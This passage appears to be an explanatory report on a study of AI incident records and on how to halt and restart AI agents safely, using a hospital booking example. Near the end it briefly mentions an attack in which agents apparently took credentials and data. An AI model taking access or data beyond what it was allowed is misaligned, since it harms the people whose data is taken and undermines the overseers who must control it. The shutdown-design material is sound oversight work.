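Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to study whether anyone had stopped harmful AI systems. He took 1,480 incidents from a May 2026 copy, used 80 to develop his method, and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

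For each incident, the two models recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had registered in advance, and decided the cases about autonomous systems and physical harm himself. Only an interruption counted as a stop, so a company's withdrawal of a product after a single completed accident did not.

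Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. In 340 of these, someone could have used an existing means of stopping it but didn't. In the other 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle but that either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
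| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For systems that acted autonomously over several steps, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that a new legal power over AI agents would achieve little unless companies also built points in their systems where authorities could apply it. But 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, which is far too few to settle whether the same is true of systems that book appointments or send payments.

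Most of the 241 stops were decisions by institutions. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, government agencies acted in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud companies cut off the system in 34, and a technical stop inside the system worked in only 32. Stops were more common for autonomous systems (32 per cent) than for tools without autonomy (18 per cent). Perez doesn't know whether this is because people watch autonomous systems more closely or because they are more dangerous.

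The database probably understates how often AI systems are stopped successfully. A hospital that quietly halts a faulty agent before it harms anyone is unlikely to be recorded there, while a famous failure probably will be. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to reported incidents, not to AI systems in general.

The classification also involved difficult judgements. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. He re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The table depends especially on his rule of counting deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a gap in the law, although no technology can reliably screen such content before people publish it. Counting these cases as technical gaps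 would make the legal share much smaller for informational, economic and societal harms.

### Why stopping midway does damage

A patient's AI agent reschedules her scan by canceling the Tuesday appointment and then booking one for Thursday. If the booking system starts rejecting changes between these two steps, she has no appointment.

The number of patients in this position is the number of moves agents start per hour multiplied by the time between the two steps. At 600 moves an hour, a 20-second gap leaves about three patients between appointments at any moment. If agents wait ten minutes for the patient to confirm the new time, 100 patients are between appointments. An instant halt would leave all of them without a scan, so the office's order could cause the same harm it was meant to prevent.

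Abrupt stops have long been a problem in factories. In a chemical plant, cutting the power mid-reaction can release the pressure or toxic gas that the equipment was containing. Perez explains that operators instead shut a plant down in a set order, and that machinery standards distinguish an immediate loss of power from a controlled stop that removes the power at the end. An AI agent also leaves things running after it stops, such as tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has already sent to other systems, so a halt at 9 a.m. might not prevent a cancellation scheduled for noon.

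In a controlled stop, the booking system could first refuse any new request to move an appointment. If an agent had cancelled an appointment without booking another, the system would restore the old one. If another patient had already taken the slot, a member of staff would have to resolve the conflict. Letting agents finish their moves would be quicker but riskier, because they might be making the mistake that led to the order.

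In the safe state, every patient would have the appointment she last agreed to or be on a list for staff to call, no agent change would be waiting in a queue, agents would be able to read but not write, and people would still be able to make urgent changes. The operator should be able to check all four conditions before it tells the office that the order has taken effect.

The booking system could prevent most half-finished moves by treating the cancellation and the new booking as one change, so that either both happen or neither does. Databases have worked this way for decades. But many agents lack such safeguards, and an agent that works across several companies' systems can't easily get them. If it has cancelled a scan, booked a taxi and told an employer about a day off, no single database can reverse all three.

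Someone also has to do the agents' work during the halt. If one in ten of the 5,400 blocked changes is urgent and each takes a five-minute telephone call, the calls will take 45 hours of staff time, or about eight people answering telephones for the whole six hours. Perez recommends fallbacks that don't depend on AI, but a hospital that has moved its appointments staff to other jobs may not have eight people free on a Monday morning.

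### Starting again

When the order expires at 3 p.m., the agents could cause a second problem by all retrying at once. Suppose all 5,400 blocked changes are still waiting, and the data connection can handle 2,000 agent changes an hour. New changes arrive at 900 an hour, which leaves room for 1,100 old ones, so the backlog takes almost five hours to clear. It could take longer if the agents keep resending refused requests.

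Many of the waiting changes will also be out of date. A patient who phoned at 11 a.m. may already have a new appointment, which her agent's old request would undo. Agents should discard their waiting requests, read the current bookings and, if anything has changed, ask the patient again.

The fault may still be there when the order expires. By 3 p.m. the office should know which agents cancelled the scans and whether somebody has fixed those agents. If it doesn't, it could ask for an extension that covers only the agents it still suspects. Identifying the agents is much easier if the booking system records which agent made each change.

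The operator should also replace any keys that a faulty or hijacked agent could have copied, because someone else could still use them after the agent is halted. After the Hugging Face attack, Casar complained that OpenAI had not told Congress what became of the credentials and data its agents took.

OpenAI's restart after that attack is a reasonable model. The company paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored a limited, more secure way to run code. It reviewed each type of work separately and moved safety research to the new environments first. Some work was still on hold weeks later. The hospitals could let agents change routine appointments at one hospital for an hour, compare the results with what patients had asked for, and then add other hospitals. Scans should come last because the agents went wrong there.
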